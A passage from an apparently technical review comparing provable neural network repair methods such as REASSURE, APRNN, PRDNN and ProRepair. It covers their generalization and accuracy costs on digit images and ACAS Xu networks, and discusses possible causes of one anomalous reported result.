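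Suppose a network has 200 hidden units and each one differs between two attacks with probability q, independently of the rest. The two attacks then share a region with probability (1 − q)²⁰⁰, which is 10.8 per cent when q is 1.1 per cent and 0.8 per cent when q is 2.4 per cent. An average of two differing units would explain the small network's result at radius 0.05, and an average of five would explain its result at 0.3. More units switch at a larger radius because the two attacks can differ more in every pixel. This is a rough calculation, since units in a real network are not independent, but it shows that only a few units have to switch to put an attack outside the patched region.

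Repairing more examples did not help. On the small network at radius 0.05, the share of other attacks that REASSURE fixed fell from 10.8 per cent with 50 examples to 7.2 per cent with 500. Each additional example added a new box, and each box still had only one patched region. AutoAttack still found an error in every box in every run that finished.

PRDNN and APRNN generalized better but made the network less accurate on ordinary images. With 50 examples at radius 0.05, PRDNN reduced the small network's accuracy on those images by 30.9 points and APRNN reduced it by 19.7. At radius 0.3, the reductions were 77.0 points for PRDNN and 42.9 for APRNN.

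Tao and colleagues found the same pattern with artificial fog instead of attacks. They repaired a network on 100 foggy digits, then measured the accuracy gained on 9,000 other foggy digits and the accuracy lost on 10,000 clear ones. They also tested a lookup table that stores the right answers for the 100 images.

| Hidden layers | APRNN: gained / lost | PRDNN: gained / lost | REASSURE: gained / lost | Lookup table: gained / lost |
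|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 units | 31.5 / 1.3 | 23.3 / 2.1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 8 of 100 units | 19.1 / 2.7 | 9.2 / 9.6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 8 of 200 units | 24.7 / 1.4 | 6.6 / 3.9 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

By these two measures, REASSURE did no better than the lookup table, which took less than a second to build. A REASSURE patch covers infinitely many inputs, rather than one like a table entry, but they are all so close to the repaired image that the patches did not help with the other foggy digits.

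APRNN looks much better here than in the tests by Chi and colleagues, where it lost 29.6 points after 100 repairs on a small digit network. Fog affects different digits in similar ways, so one change to the weights can correct many of them, while adversarial examples have less in common. The choice of task can therefore determine which method appears to preserve accuracy.

A harder test by Tao and colleagues used five foggy images of the digit 8, each rotated to seven angles between −30 and 30 degrees. Every weighted average of the seven versions also had to be classified as an 8, so each image gave one polytope. Even using only two-dimensional slices through the five polytopes, the team collected 3,187 linear regions, and REASSURE did not finish repairing them within a day.

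REASSURE then took 9,958 seconds to repair 500 failing regions, and the repaired network was no more accurate than before on the same five images rotated in one-degree steps. Given the same 500 points, APRNN took 88 seconds and raised accuracy on those images by 52.3 percentage points, with no loss on clear digits. When APRNN repaired the five full polytopes, it took 59 seconds and raised accuracy by 63.5 points, to over 99 per cent. This is the clearest evidence that a single linear region is too small a unit of repair for images, because the failures that remained after REASSURE's repair were rotated versions of the same images it was meant to fix.

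### The ACAS Xu result that conflicts with locality

Linear regions should be less of an obstacle for networks with five inputs than for those with 784. Chi and colleagues sampled 500 known counterexamples to the second property for each of their 35 ACAS Xu networks. They then tested each repair on 5,000 other counterexamples and on a separate set of 5,000 inputs. The table gives averages over the 35 networks. ART retrains the network's own weights against a verifier's bounds.

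| Method | Known counterexamples fixed | Other counterexamples fixed | Test inputs whose class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 95.8% | 95.5% | 13.4% |
| PRDNN | 100% | 97.3% | 88.8% |
| REASSURE | 100% | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| ART | 100% | 100% | 5.2% |
| PatchPro | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The first two columns show again that fixing every known failure does not guarantee that a network satisfies the property. REASSURE fixed all the known failures, but other counterexamples remained in 31 of the 35 networks. The same was true of PRDNN in all 35 networks.

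The last column is much harder to understand. Despite the guarantee for distant regions, the networks that REASSURE repaired disagreed with the originals on an average of 85.1 per cent of the test inputs, with a range from 27.0 per cent for one network to 96.9 per cent for another.

The intended changes to the patched regions probably don't explain the figure. The 500 counterexamples lie in at most 500 linear regions, out of an estimated 20 billion in an ACAS Xu network. Regions differ greatly in size, but these would have to contain most of the test inputs. The figure is also very different from the result for HCAS, a network of the same kind with fewer inputs, where patches on 87 regions changed the outputs by an average of 0.0004 on the training data.

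A small γ would make the transition layer wide enough to reach distant inputs. A small K could also be the cause, because corrections on small regions can be steep. If a region is 0.01 wide and the correction has to vary by 1 across it, its slope is 100, and the same affine function can reach 100 at the far side of a domain of width 1. Choosing K from the values inside the region would produce a patch that fixes every known failure but also changes the network's output almost everywhere else. But the same mistake should also have reduced accuracy on the digit networks, where REASSURE lost none.

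A scoring error is another possible cause. ACAS Xu chooses the advisory with the lowest score, whereas Chi and colleagues define the predicted class as the one with the highest. If the test program applied one rule to the original network and the other to the repaired one, most inputs would appear to change. This could also explain PRDNN's 88.8 per cent. But the error would have to affect only some of the tools, since PatchPro and ART have low figures in the same table.

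Another result in the same paper is hard to reconcile with locality. On the convolutional digit network at radius 0.05, AutoAttack defeated the REASSURE-repaired version on all 10,000 test images. After 50 repairs, the CARE and APRNN versions each resisted the attack on about 70 per cent of the images, even though CARE had fixed none of the known failures. The original network was therefore probably about as resistant, and 50 small patches should not have changed its resistance on images outside the patched regions.

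The two comparisons by other groups do not explain the 85.1 per cent that Chi and colleagues report for REASSURE. Tao and colleagues ran REASSURE only on digit networks. Ma and colleagues argue that repairs damage accuracy when they make large changes to a network's last layers. That might explain PRDNN's figure but not REASSURE's, because a REASSURE patch leaves the network's weights unchanged. Chi and colleagues give no γ, K or input scaling for their REASSURE runs, and they treat the 85.1 per cent as an ordinary result.

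Anyone who has the repaired networks could find the cause with a short calculation. For each test input whose class changed, compute V for every patched region, take the smallest value, and evaluate the patch:

- If V is zero, the input lies in a patched region and the change is intended.
- If V is between 0 and 1/γ, the input is in a transition layer, so γ is too small.
- If V is at least 1/γ but the patch is not zero, K is too small or rounding has spoiled the patch.
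- If the patch is zero, the two networks give the same output, so the error is in the comparison.

PatchPro's zero is easier to explain, because its indicator leaves the network's output unchanged for every input outside the property's box. A test set drawn from outside the box would therefore give zero no matter how crude the patch was, and it would not measure how many advisories changed inside the box.

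### Repairing a property over a whole region

Repairs that start from individual points can leave counterexamples, as they did on ACAS Xu. Tao and colleagues instead used APRNN to repair one ACAS Xu network, N₂,₉, over whole boxes of inputs. This network should satisfy five of the benchmark's properties. They chose 24 boxes that contained violations and required the repaired network to satisfy the properties on every input in a box and give all those inputs the same advisory.

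APRNN took 56 seconds, and its repair also fixed all 169,625 counterexamples collected outside the 24 boxes. PRDNN could not handle five-dimensional boxes, so it used 1,368 sampled points. It took 848 seconds and fixed 92.6 per cent of the outside counterexamples, but the network it repaired still had violations inside the boxes.

Both repairs also created new violations. Of roughly 284 million points where the original network satisfied the properties, 0.60 per cent violated them after repair with APRNN and 0.45 per cent after repair with PRDNN. In tests by Chi and colleagues on the same network, PRDNN changed the class of 94.9 per cent of test inputs. That result is compatible with the lower figures, which come from a different repair task and count only violations. A network can change most of its advisories without violating any of the five properties.

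To remove the remaining violations, Tao and colleagues divided all the inputs that the five properties cover into 27,600 simplices, the five-dimensional counterparts of triangles. APRNN repaired the network on all of them in 102 seconds, so the repaired network provably satisfies all five properties. Tao and colleagues do not report how many advisories the repair changed, so its effect on the network's ordinary behaviour is unknown.

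APRNN needs a list of the input region's vertices, which limits how many dimensions the region can have. A simplex in five dimensions has only six vertices, but a box in 16 dimensions has 65,536. In a test where 16 pixels of a digit image could vary, the repair took 13,193 seconds.

ProRepair, by Ma and colleagues, relies on splitting and a verifier, so it doesn't need the vertices or require each unit to stay in one state throughout the region. In their tests, it repaired all 36 cases in which a network violated a safety property, while the best earlier method repaired eight. It also handled regions with 18 times as many dimensions. On individual inputs, it was 5 to 2,000 times as fast as earlier methods that provide proofs.

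They also repaired a classifier with a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the network give an attacker's chosen answer. APRNN reduced the classifier's accuracy by nearly 40 per cent and ProRepair by 1.5 per cent. They attribute the difference to ProRepair leaving the later layers unchanged.

Success on these region-wide tasks does not seem to depend on whether a method adds a patch. PatchPro adds one, while ART, APRNN and ProRepair change the original weights, and all four have repaired networks over whole regions for ACAS Xu or similar safety properties. Each covers the region with pieces and proves the property on every piece. REASSURE could do the same if it were given a complete list of the violating regions, as it was for HCAS. In the ACAS Xu tests, it started from 500 points, and its proof covered only the regions around them.
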